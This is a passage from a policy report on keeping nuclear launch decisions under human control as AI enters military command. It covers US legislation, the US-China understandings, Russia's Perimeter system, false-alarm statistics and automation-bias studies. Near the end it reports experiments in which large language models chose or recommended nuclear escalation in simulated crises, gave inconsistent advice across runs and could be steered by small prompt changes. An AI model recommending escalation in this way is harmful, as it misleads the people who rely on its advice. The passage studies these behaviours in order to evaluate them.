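The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee's Republican majority accepted language on military AI that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee otherwise favored autonomous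 weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the nuclear ban is an exception in a permissive text, as it was in the commission's chapter.

This is the closest a bipartisan US bill has come to making the commission's rule binding. A program that picked a strike option and ordered human crews to launch would break the rule, because it would have made the decision. A dead hand system would probably break it too, although a government could argue that the leader made the decision by turning the system on. Markey's requirement that humans control when nuclear weapons are used would have countered that argument more clearly.

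The draft does not restrict the use of AI in warning or targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons in a separate bill on 2 June, the *SAM AI Bill* (U.S. Senate, 2026), but the committee did not adopt the ban. The bill also classes any use of AI in nuclear command and control as a "high-consequence" application.

By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's was still the committee version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for limits on military AI in the final act, and Congress was still debating other parts of the bill in early December. The nuclear ban will become law only if it is in the final text that both chambers pass and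 the president signs. Negotiators could also weaken the ban to a statement of policy, which would leave the law roughly as section 1638 left it.

### What the second Trump administration has done

The second Trump administration has not issued a Nuclear Posture Review, and its less formal nuclear strategy review was still under way in September 2026. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, are leading that review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Their August preview focused on giving the president more options for limited nuclear use in a regional war.

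Their assurance that declaratory policy would stay the same is only weak evidence that the human-control pledge still stands, because the Arms Control Association does not report that either man mentioned human control. Colby said he aimed to give "the president and secretary credible, rational nuclear options", which assumes that a human would decide but does not promise it.

Strategic Command has promoted AI mainly as a way to inform that decision. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a Pentagon intelligence conference that AI and data analytics would improve commanders' awareness of events and help integrate conventional and nuclear forces. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, reports the speech and warns that shared controls for the two kinds of forces could make them hard to tell apart, so an enemy might mistake a conventional strike for an attack on its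 nuclear weapons. Correll has continued to argue for that integration as a way to deter an enemy from using nuclear weapons in a regional war.

The administration's general policy on AI favors speed. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo covers military AI as a whole and can hardly be read as permission to automate a nuclear launch. But it makes a voluntary limit look less secure, particularly as the Pentagon is modernizing nuclear command and control. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that warning systems are already semi-automated, and AI could change how they process, verify and present information. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems.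 Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was entering nuclear systems before governments had the safeguards to manage it.

### Is a statute needed?

The best reason for a statute is that a president could not undo it alone. The president would have to ask Congress to change it, probably in public, and other governments would have time to react. A statutory ban would therefore give rivals somewhat better evidence of American intentions than a sentence in a posture review. Guerra also recommends legislation as a confidence-building measure toward China, because Congress can act without first settling the dispute over Taiwan that has held up nuclear talks.

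A ban may also be easier to pass before anyone wants the forbidden system. ARI, an AI policy group, argues that once the military has bought a conventional autonomous weapon system, the program gains supporters and the forces come to depend on it. The same could happen with nuclear command and control, where equipment stays in service for decades.

Opponents of a statute can reply that nobody in authority is proposing to let a machine order a nuclear strike. The president has no obvious wish to give up the decision, and Congress could refuse the money the Pentagon would need to replace the present system. This is a fair argument against treating a statute as urgent, but a weaker one against passing it, because part of the defense budget is classified and a small software change might not appear as a separate program.

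A president might also object that a ban on machine authorization interferes with his role as commander in chief. That objection looks weak, though no court has tested it, because the president could still order any strike he could order before. Congress also already legislates on nuclear forces. Every year since fiscal 2017 it has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 long-range land-based missiles, and in the fiscal 2026 act it wrote that minimum into the permanent US Code, according to FAS's *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. Rules about command are, however, more sensitive than rules about the number of missiles.

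The objection about flexibility depends on how much a law covers. Markey's bill might have covered software that helps match weapons to targets, if lawyers classed it as part of an autonomous weapons system. A rule requiring a human at every critical step could also complicate the use of automatic sensors, and statutory definitions of AI are slow to change. ARI considers autonomy most useful where an enemy has cut communications, and a nuclear planner could make the same case for a war in which the capital has been destroyed. But the president could prepare for that by delegating authority to officers. The Senate committee's wording would still allow this, and would also allow AI to detect launches, merge sensor data and draft strike options. The government would lose only the option of letting a machine make the decision, which it already says it does not want.

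## Have China and Russia made the same commitment?

China came close in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not published an equivalent pledge. In November 2026, a US official described a newer, much looser understanding with China on military AI, but China's own account of the talks does not include it.

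### American requests to China

The Chinese experts who hesitated over a pledge before 2021 were not speaking for their government. For three years after the commission's report, the US government made little public effort to get an official answer from China. The clearest request came on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, a senior official in the State Department's arms control bureau, told an online briefing that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", as The Japan Times (2024) reported.

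Dean described the American commitment in stronger terms than the government had used in writing. In a 2022 joint paper with Britain and France, the United States promised "human control and involvement" and did not mention AI. According to Fox News, Dean said that a decision on nuclear employment "would only be made by a human being" and that the United States would never defer it to AI. His wording nearly matches the commission's. China and Russia were left with two American versions to match, Dean's, which reserves the decision for humans, and the joint paper's, which covers human involvement in the actions around that decision.

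Dean added that a statement would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. The P5 are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. Dean seems to have wanted all five to make the same statement, together or in turn.

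In April 2024, the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* noted that China had so far declined to continue talks on reducing nuclear risks. That July, China suspended arms control talks to protest US arms sales to Taiwan.

In September 2024, China attended a summit on military AI in Seoul but did not endorse the "Blueprint for Action" that about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed there. The blueprint called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, in nearly the same words as the 2022 joint paper.

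### The Lima understanding

Two months later, Xi agreed to shorter wording when he met Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both men endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

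Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the American sentence on nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had told reporters that the agreement would be "reflected in the readout" (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). That suggests American officials had agreed on the wording with the Chinese side and knew where it would appear.

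Sullivan called it the first time the United States and China had made this statement. The United States Institute of Peace described it as the first time China had done so, which is more informative because the United States had already made its own pledge in 2022.

Like the commission's proposed statement, the sentence covers only the decision, so China could still automate the other steps. This may be why Xi could accept it after his government had declined the Seoul document, which also covered the actions before and after the decision. But China may equally have objected to something else in the Seoul document, most of which was not about nuclear weapons.

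"Human control over the decision" is also a little weaker than the commission's rule. If a machine chose to launch and an officer had two minutes to cancel the order, a government could argue that a human controlled the decision. The commission's wording, which excluded AI by name, would not allow this. The Lima sentence does not mention AI, although it appears in a paragraph about AI.

Neither leader signed anything. The understanding consists of matching passages in two summaries, with no definitions, follow-up meeting or means of checking compliance. The word "maintain" implies that both countries already kept the use of nuclear weapons under human control.

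The commitment to human control was easy for China to make. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so under its stated policy a Chinese leader would only order retaliation, and would have less need than an American president to decide before incoming warheads landed. The promise may become harder to keep. The Pentagon has reported that China is building the warning systems it would need to launch its missiles while an enemy's were still in flight, which would put its leaders under the same time pressure as an American president.

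Beijing could also treat this as an AI issue rather than an arms control issue. The White House presented the sentence as the result of a dialogue on AI and of each country's support for the other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. Xi did not have to discuss how many warheads China has or resume the talks his government had suspended.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two governments took up military AI again under Donald Trump. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November.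 ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) These steps are closer to another of the commission's recommendations, regular talks with China on AI and crisis stability, than to the nuclear pledge.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

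No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That sentence does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons, and the account records no reply from Trump on the subject.

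| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American source | Written White House readout | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese source | Official summary with the same point | Official account with only a general remark about AI |
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" that AI makes, or "major military actions" |
| What humans must do | Control the decision | Be involved |
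| Nuclear weapons | Named | Not named |

Bessent's formula is broader because it also covers conventional war. Read literally, a rule about "any military decisions" would cover much that militaries already automate. The United States would be in breach of it, because American warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor's approval. The second half of his sentence is more realistic, but its scope depends on what counts as a "major" action, which he did not define.

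A nuclear strike would surely count. But the formula might protect the nuclear decision less well than the Lima sentence does, because "involved" demands so little. Later in the interview, Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a program chose the strike and human crews launched it, that version of his rule would be satisfied, but the Lima sentence would be breached because no human controlled the decision.

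It is unclear how much Xi agreed to. He may have accepted Bessent's formula in conversation and chosen not to publish it. Or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into something more specific. Bessent was listing the achievements of the president's trip, which gave him a reason to present Xi's position favorably. There is a small precedent for the two sides describing an agreement differently. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News, but two months later Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence".

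Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders could still put it in writing. They plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Xinhua reported that their governments will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them. Nothing public suggests that the Shenzhen formula replaces the Lima sentence, but nobody seems to have reaffirmed that sentence in Shenzhen.

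### Perimeter, Russia's "dead hand"

Russia inherited the best-known system for nuclear retaliation after the death of a country's leaders. The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985, at a time when its leaders feared that American missiles could reach Moscow before they could respond. The fullest account in English is David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system. In outline, it worked like this:

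1. The leadership switched the system on during a crisis. It was not meant to be fully active in peacetime.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, radiation, shocks in the ground and changes in air pressure.
3. Equipment checked whether the links to the military leadership still worked. If they did, nothing further happened.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
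5. The officers fired command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Accounts differ over step 4. Hoffman and Yarynich say that people are involved at that step, and Hoffman adds that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. But Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told American interviewers in 1992 that the system would launch all the missiles automatically once the sensors were triggered, even if every commander was dead. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told the same interviewers that he had helped design an automatic system and that the military leadership turned it down.

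Surikov's account may reconcile the other two if Korobushin was describing the rejected design or leaving out the officers for simplicity. Yarynich's version is more convincing because he had worked on the system and could describe the bunker and its crew. Still, all of this is testimony from a few men about the 1980s, and Russia has released no documents that would settle the question.

Less is public about Perimeter today. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that the system existed and was on combat duty, but he did not establish whether officers still make the final decision. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Trump of the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel, and Trump said the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev had an interest in sounding frightening,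 so his remark is poor evidence of how the system works. It shows, though, that a Russian politician saw some use in leaving the question open.

If Hoffman is right, Russia could make the commission's pledge without dismantling Perimeter, because officers decide whether to fire the command rockets. The officers would be cut off in a bunker and know very little about what had happened, but the commission's wording does not require them to know more. Perimeter would also be consistent with the Lima sentence. The system is therefore not enough to explain Russia's silence, unless it is more automatic than Yarynich described or Moscow prefers to leave others uncertain.

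### Russia's statements and the end of New START

Russia's closest equivalent to a commitment is in its nuclear doctrine. The version that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 states, as the 2020 version did, that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Like the American handbook that the commission relied on, the doctrine rules out machines only by implication. It describes Russian procedure and is not a promise to other countries.

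The doctrine also shows why Russia might want a fallback. One of its conditions for possible nuclear use is an attack on important state or military sites that would disrupt a nuclear response.

Russia had not published a matching statement in response to Dean's request by early December 2026. The war in Ukraine removed most of the occasions for making one. The commission had wanted the United States to raise AI in its regular strategic talks with Russia, but Washington suspended those talks after the invasion in February 2022. A year later Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia also refused new talks because of American support for Ukraine, as Mallory Stewart, the head of Dean's bureau, discussed with the Arms Control Association in May 2024.

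New START expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this mainly to the war and to American worries that the US arsenal might be too small as China's grows. The treaty did not cover who or what may order a launch. Negotiators working on a successor could easily have added a short declaration on human control, but no such negotiations took place.

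The war helps explain why there is no joint statement, but it is a weaker explanation for why Russia has made no statement of its own. Putin could have affirmed human control in any speech, without inspectors, negotiators or American agreement. China affirmed it while refusing to discuss its arsenal. Russian leaders may have seen no reason to do the United States a favor, or they may have thought their doctrine already covered the point. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

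### Texts for all countries

Governments that promise human control on their own initiative still oppose or avoid texts that would make it a rule for all countries.

| Text | Nuclear content | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political declaration on military AI, November 2023 | None, after the State Department dropped a sentence from the February version | Author | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
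| Seoul "Blueprint for Action", September 2024 | Human control and involvement in critical actions | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, May 2026 | No agreed outcome document | | | |

The State Department weakened the American case early when it removed the nuclear sentence from the declaration in 2023. The February version would have associated every country that endorsed it with the rule on human control. The sentence may have put off governments without nuclear weapons, which had no such decisions to make and might not have wanted to endorse a text that took nuclear use for granted. That is a guess, but dropping the sentence made the declaration easier to join.

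The UN resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the most direct test. It demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications until all nuclear weapons are gone. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

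The three governments that jointly promised human control in 2022 voted in 2025 against a resolution demanding it. China was not among the nine states that voted against the resolution, but it did not vote for it either. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, write that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which they call unsurprising.

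A government could sincerely keep humans in charge of launch orders and still vote against the resolution because it does not want the General Assembly to supervise the rest of its command system. The resolution's demand applies to entire command systems, including sensors and communications that already run automatically, and is tied to the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers do not want others to press on them. The resolution also goes beyond authorization. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* explains that experts worry about false or corrupted data "poisoning" nuclear decisions, and that the resolution encourages states to study such dangers together. But the vote made it awkward for Washington to accuse Moscow of evading the subject, since both had voted against the resolution.

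The treaty conference in May 2026 was another chance to seek the commitment, because all the P5 countries belong to the treaty. It ended without agreement on an outcome document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. Any language on AI would have needed the consent of every member, including Russia and the United States.

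In its November 2026 paper, Perry World House nevertheless argues that AI is one of the more promising routes to reducing nuclear risk. Governments worry about AI for many reasons, and they may accept a limit on its nuclear uses while refusing to limit the weapons themselves. The paper argues that an agreement would remain useful for years, despite the usual objection that the technology changes too fast, because what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb it, and they do so slowly. It adds that companies' testing standards are already partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programs.

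The Lima understanding is the best evidence for this argument, but it is a single case. The same paper says that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons but have not yet made "formal commitments" to renounce one. That claim is too strong if a published national pledge counts as formal, but correct if the term means a binding agreement between nuclear powers, since none exists.

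### Did Washington mount a pressure campaign?

There is no public sign that the United States tried the international campaign of condemnation that the commission had proposed. Dean instead invited a statement, saying that Washington would "welcome" one. In July 2024 his colleague Alexandra Bell spoke on the sidelines of a larger conference, at a meeting on guardrails for new technology in nuclear decisions hosted by a European think tank and the German foreign ministry. Bell (2024), in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, offered ordinary diplomatic thanks to the hosts for taking up topics that needed "new and innovative thinking".

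After Lima, Russia was the only obvious target left for a campaign to secure the commitment. But the Biden administration was already condemning Russia for its war in Ukraine and its nuclear threats, and complaining that it hadn't made the commitment would have added little.

The second Trump administration has shown even less interest. DiNanno (2026), who oversees the State Department's arms control work, told the Senate in March that the department had merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. Dean's old bureau no longer exists as a separate office, though its successor could still take up the subject. By September 2026, China and the United States had partly swapped the roles the commission had imagined for them. Xi urged at the White House that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'*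 (2026).

The commission had expected a refusal to attract attention, but that depended on someone pointing it out. Russia has not made the statement in the more than two and a half years since Dean's request, and Washington has not publicly drawn attention to this.

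## Does a human who authorizes a strike control the decision?

A president can give the order himself and still have little control over the decision if software has shaped what he sees, how long he has to think and which options reach him. This is the most serious objection to the commission's rule, which requires a human to authorize a strike but does not cover the rest of the process. The commission wanted AI to help with early warning, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review did not specify how much a human must do in "informing" a president's decision.

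Suppose a warning system merges data from several sensors and reports that missiles are probably on their way. An officer who has never known the system to be wrong passes the report on. A second program ranks three strike options, and the president, with six minutes left to decide, picks the first. He has authorized the strike, so the United States has followed the commission's rule. But an error at any earlier step could have led him to give the same order.

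### Why most alarms would be false

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows why. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real system:

- The system detects 99 percent of real attacks.
- It gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years.
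- The chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000.

The chance that an alarm is real equals the chance of a correct alarm divided by the chance of any alarm:

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

An alarm is therefore real about 1 percent of the time. A million days would bring, on average, about 100 false alarms and one real attack, which the system would almost certainly catch. Even if the system caught every attack, the figure would stay at about 1 percent. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 9 percent.

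A second sensor helps much more, provided that its errors are independent of the first one's. The table assumes that both sensors have the same error rates.

| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One system sounds an alarm | 1% |
| Two independent systems both sound an alarm | 99% |
| Both sound an alarm, but the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 9% |
| One sounds an alarm and the other, independent system stays silent | 0.01% |

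Two independent systems would both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, which is why their agreement is so convincing. The United States compares infrared satellite data with radar for this reason. The drawback is small, since a government that waited for both alarms would miss about 2 percent of attacks, instead of 1 percent with one system.

AI could weaken this safeguard without anyone removing a sensor. If one model processes both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in the model could cause false alarms in both. The same could happen with two models if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. The third row of the table shows how much even a modest overlap matters.

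The result also depends on the political situation. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, as it might be in a severe crisis, a single alarm is real about 91 percent of the time. A commander would then have good reason to take it seriously, but the other 9 percent of alarms would be false, when a false alarm could do the most harm.

### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko satellite system reported an American missile attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his superiors, and he correctly reported a malfunction. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, the system showed five launches. Petrov knew it had been unreliable before, and Soviet radars had detected nothing, though it was probably too early for them to detect missiles. He also doubted that the United States would start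 a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Petrov's reasoning roughly followed Bayes' rule. He considered how unlikely such an attack was and gave limited weight to a single sensor with a poor record.

He had no authority to launch anything. His job corresponded to step 2 of the American sequence. The 2022 review's wording probably covers that step, but the commission's rule does not.

It is hard to know how close this false alarm came to causing war. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system, but Petrov's superiors might have doubted the report too. One case also can't establish how often people catch such errors, because another officer might have passed the alarm on. Oko did not use machine learning, so the danger of a convincing false alarm is older than modern AI.

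### When software merges the evidence

Petrov could tell that his alarm came from satellites alone, but a commander who receives one merged estimate may not be able to tell which sensors it came from. If the screen shows a 90 percent chance of attack, he needs to know whether radar supports that figure or the software has given great weight to one burst of heat. The case with radar support resembles the second row of the table, and the case that rests on one burst of heat resembles the first.

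Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, connect this to the "black box" problem, in which people often cannot tell how an AI model reached a conclusion. They add that corrupted training data could skew the output without anyone noticing. They cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, who argues that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt the system's decisions in an emergency. A commander who cannot inspect the reasoning might therefore ignore a correct warning as well as accept a false one.

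Engineers could reduce the problem by displaying each sensor's reading next to the merged result. That would help only if the commander had time to check the readings and was willing to disagree with the merged result.

### Would an officer overrule the machine?

Automation bias is the main reason to think that a human who authorizes a strike might not control the decision. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn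 randomized whether the advice was attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence in AI among people who know a little about it. But they counted every change, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes.

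In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent.

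Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 percent of rounds compared with 45.1 percent. These figures may exaggerate people's distrust of AI. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet rounds are close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). So the count may include cadets who were already right and had nothing to change.

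The results suggest that education or training may help, but the experiment can't show that West Point caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI to begin with, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also students looking at pictures of aircraft for a little course credit. A general assessing a nuclear attack would have far more experience and a staff to consult, but would also be under far more pressure.

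The study may understate how strong automation bias would be in a warning center, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a warning officer may see the machine's alarm first. Kahn and colleagues also cite a research review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate. The system in the calculation gives a false alarm about once every 27 years, so an officer could go a whole career without seeing one and learn to trust the system.

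### Less time and a ranked list

AI could give a president more time by processing sensor data faster, but a military can also use the time saved to act sooner. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven targeting system in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Speed was an advantage in that conventional war, and nuclear commanders have different priorities, but the example shows that faster analysis does not automatically lead to longer deliberation.

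Strategic Command wants speed as well as human control. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, quotes a March 2025 statement to the Senate by General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same statement, two months into President Trump's second term, Cotton repeated the 2022 review's pledge almost word for word. The two aims are compatible in principle, but each minute that planners cut from the process makes it harder for the human in the loop to question the software's output.

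The order of the options can matter too. If a program lists a limited nuclear strike first and waiting third, a president with only a few minutes to decide may give the first most of his attention. The program might also leave out an option, such as calling the other leader. Human advisers have always been able to steer presidents this way, but a president can ask an adviser why he left something out, and several advisers may disagree. If they all use the same model, they may all bring him the same list.

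### What AI models recommend in a nuclear crisis

A ranked list would be especially worrying if the model that produced it was biased toward escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

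At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but two of these resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

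The game explains some of this aggression, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. 21 games are also too few to give precise percentages.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found more restraint in a much larger test, reported in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied which country the model was advising and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers. The share that recommended either a nuclear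 threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Payne counted games with nuclear use, and the two sides together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games that long would include at least one use. That is still only half of Payne's figure, and the rewards for escalation may explain much of the remaining difference.

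When models act as advisers, their inconsistency may matter more than their average aggressiveness. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try might have produced the opposite advice.

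Small changes in the instructions can change a model's advice too. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear power in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Most models outside the Claude family recommended a launch almost regardless of language. The game was artificial, and launching guaranteed victory, so these rates are weak evidence of what models would recommend in a real crisis. But they show that testing a model in only one language can be misleading.

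These experiments do not establish how a real commander would behave. The aircraft experiments tested people who received simple advice from an imaginary algorithm, while Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues tested models with no person making the final choice. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people. The missing experiment would give experienced officers a model's ranked options in a realistic exercise and compare their choices with those of officers without the model. Even that experiment could not reproduce the fear of causing a real nuclear war.

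### The case for a narrow rule

Keeping AI out of every step before the order could make a mistaken launch more likely. If software cut the false alarms in the earlier example to a tenth, a single alarm would be about nine times as likely to be real. Su and colleagues note that faster processing might also give leaders more time to respond.

People make mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Horowitz and Kahn give an opposite example from 2003, when errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Adding a human helps only if that person can tell when the system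 is right and when it is wrong.

Horowitz thinks the balance between too much trust and too little may change as a technology matures. At first users may expect too much of it and stop looking for errors. Later it may work better than they believe, so they may ignore good advice. He adds that fear of a nuclear accident could make militaries more careful about where they use AI, which is a reasonable but untested hope.

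Users may also be able to make models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model played eight countries. Asking it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent. Such simple remedies weaken the case for banning these models as advisers. They also show that an unknown official could strongly influence a model by adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions, which the president would probably never read.

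The best argument for the commission's narrow rule is that fewer states would probably support a longer one. China accepted the short Lima sentence after declining the broader Seoul text. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said "in some form" that humans will stay in control, though they are generous in including Russia, whose doctrine says only that the president decides. This is a good reason to begin with authorization, but authorization alone is not enough.

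### Proposals for stricter control

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would extend control in different directions.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in early warning (Horowitz) | A person takes part in judging whether an alarm is real | The person may simply accept the machine's conclusion |
| Limits by function (Su and colleagues) | Governments specify which nuclear tasks need human oversight | They define nuclear command differently and keep much of it secret |
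| Testing and safety standards (Su and colleagues; Jensen and colleagues) | Developers must show that a system is reliable before anyone depends on it | Nuclear attacks are too rare to provide realistic tests |

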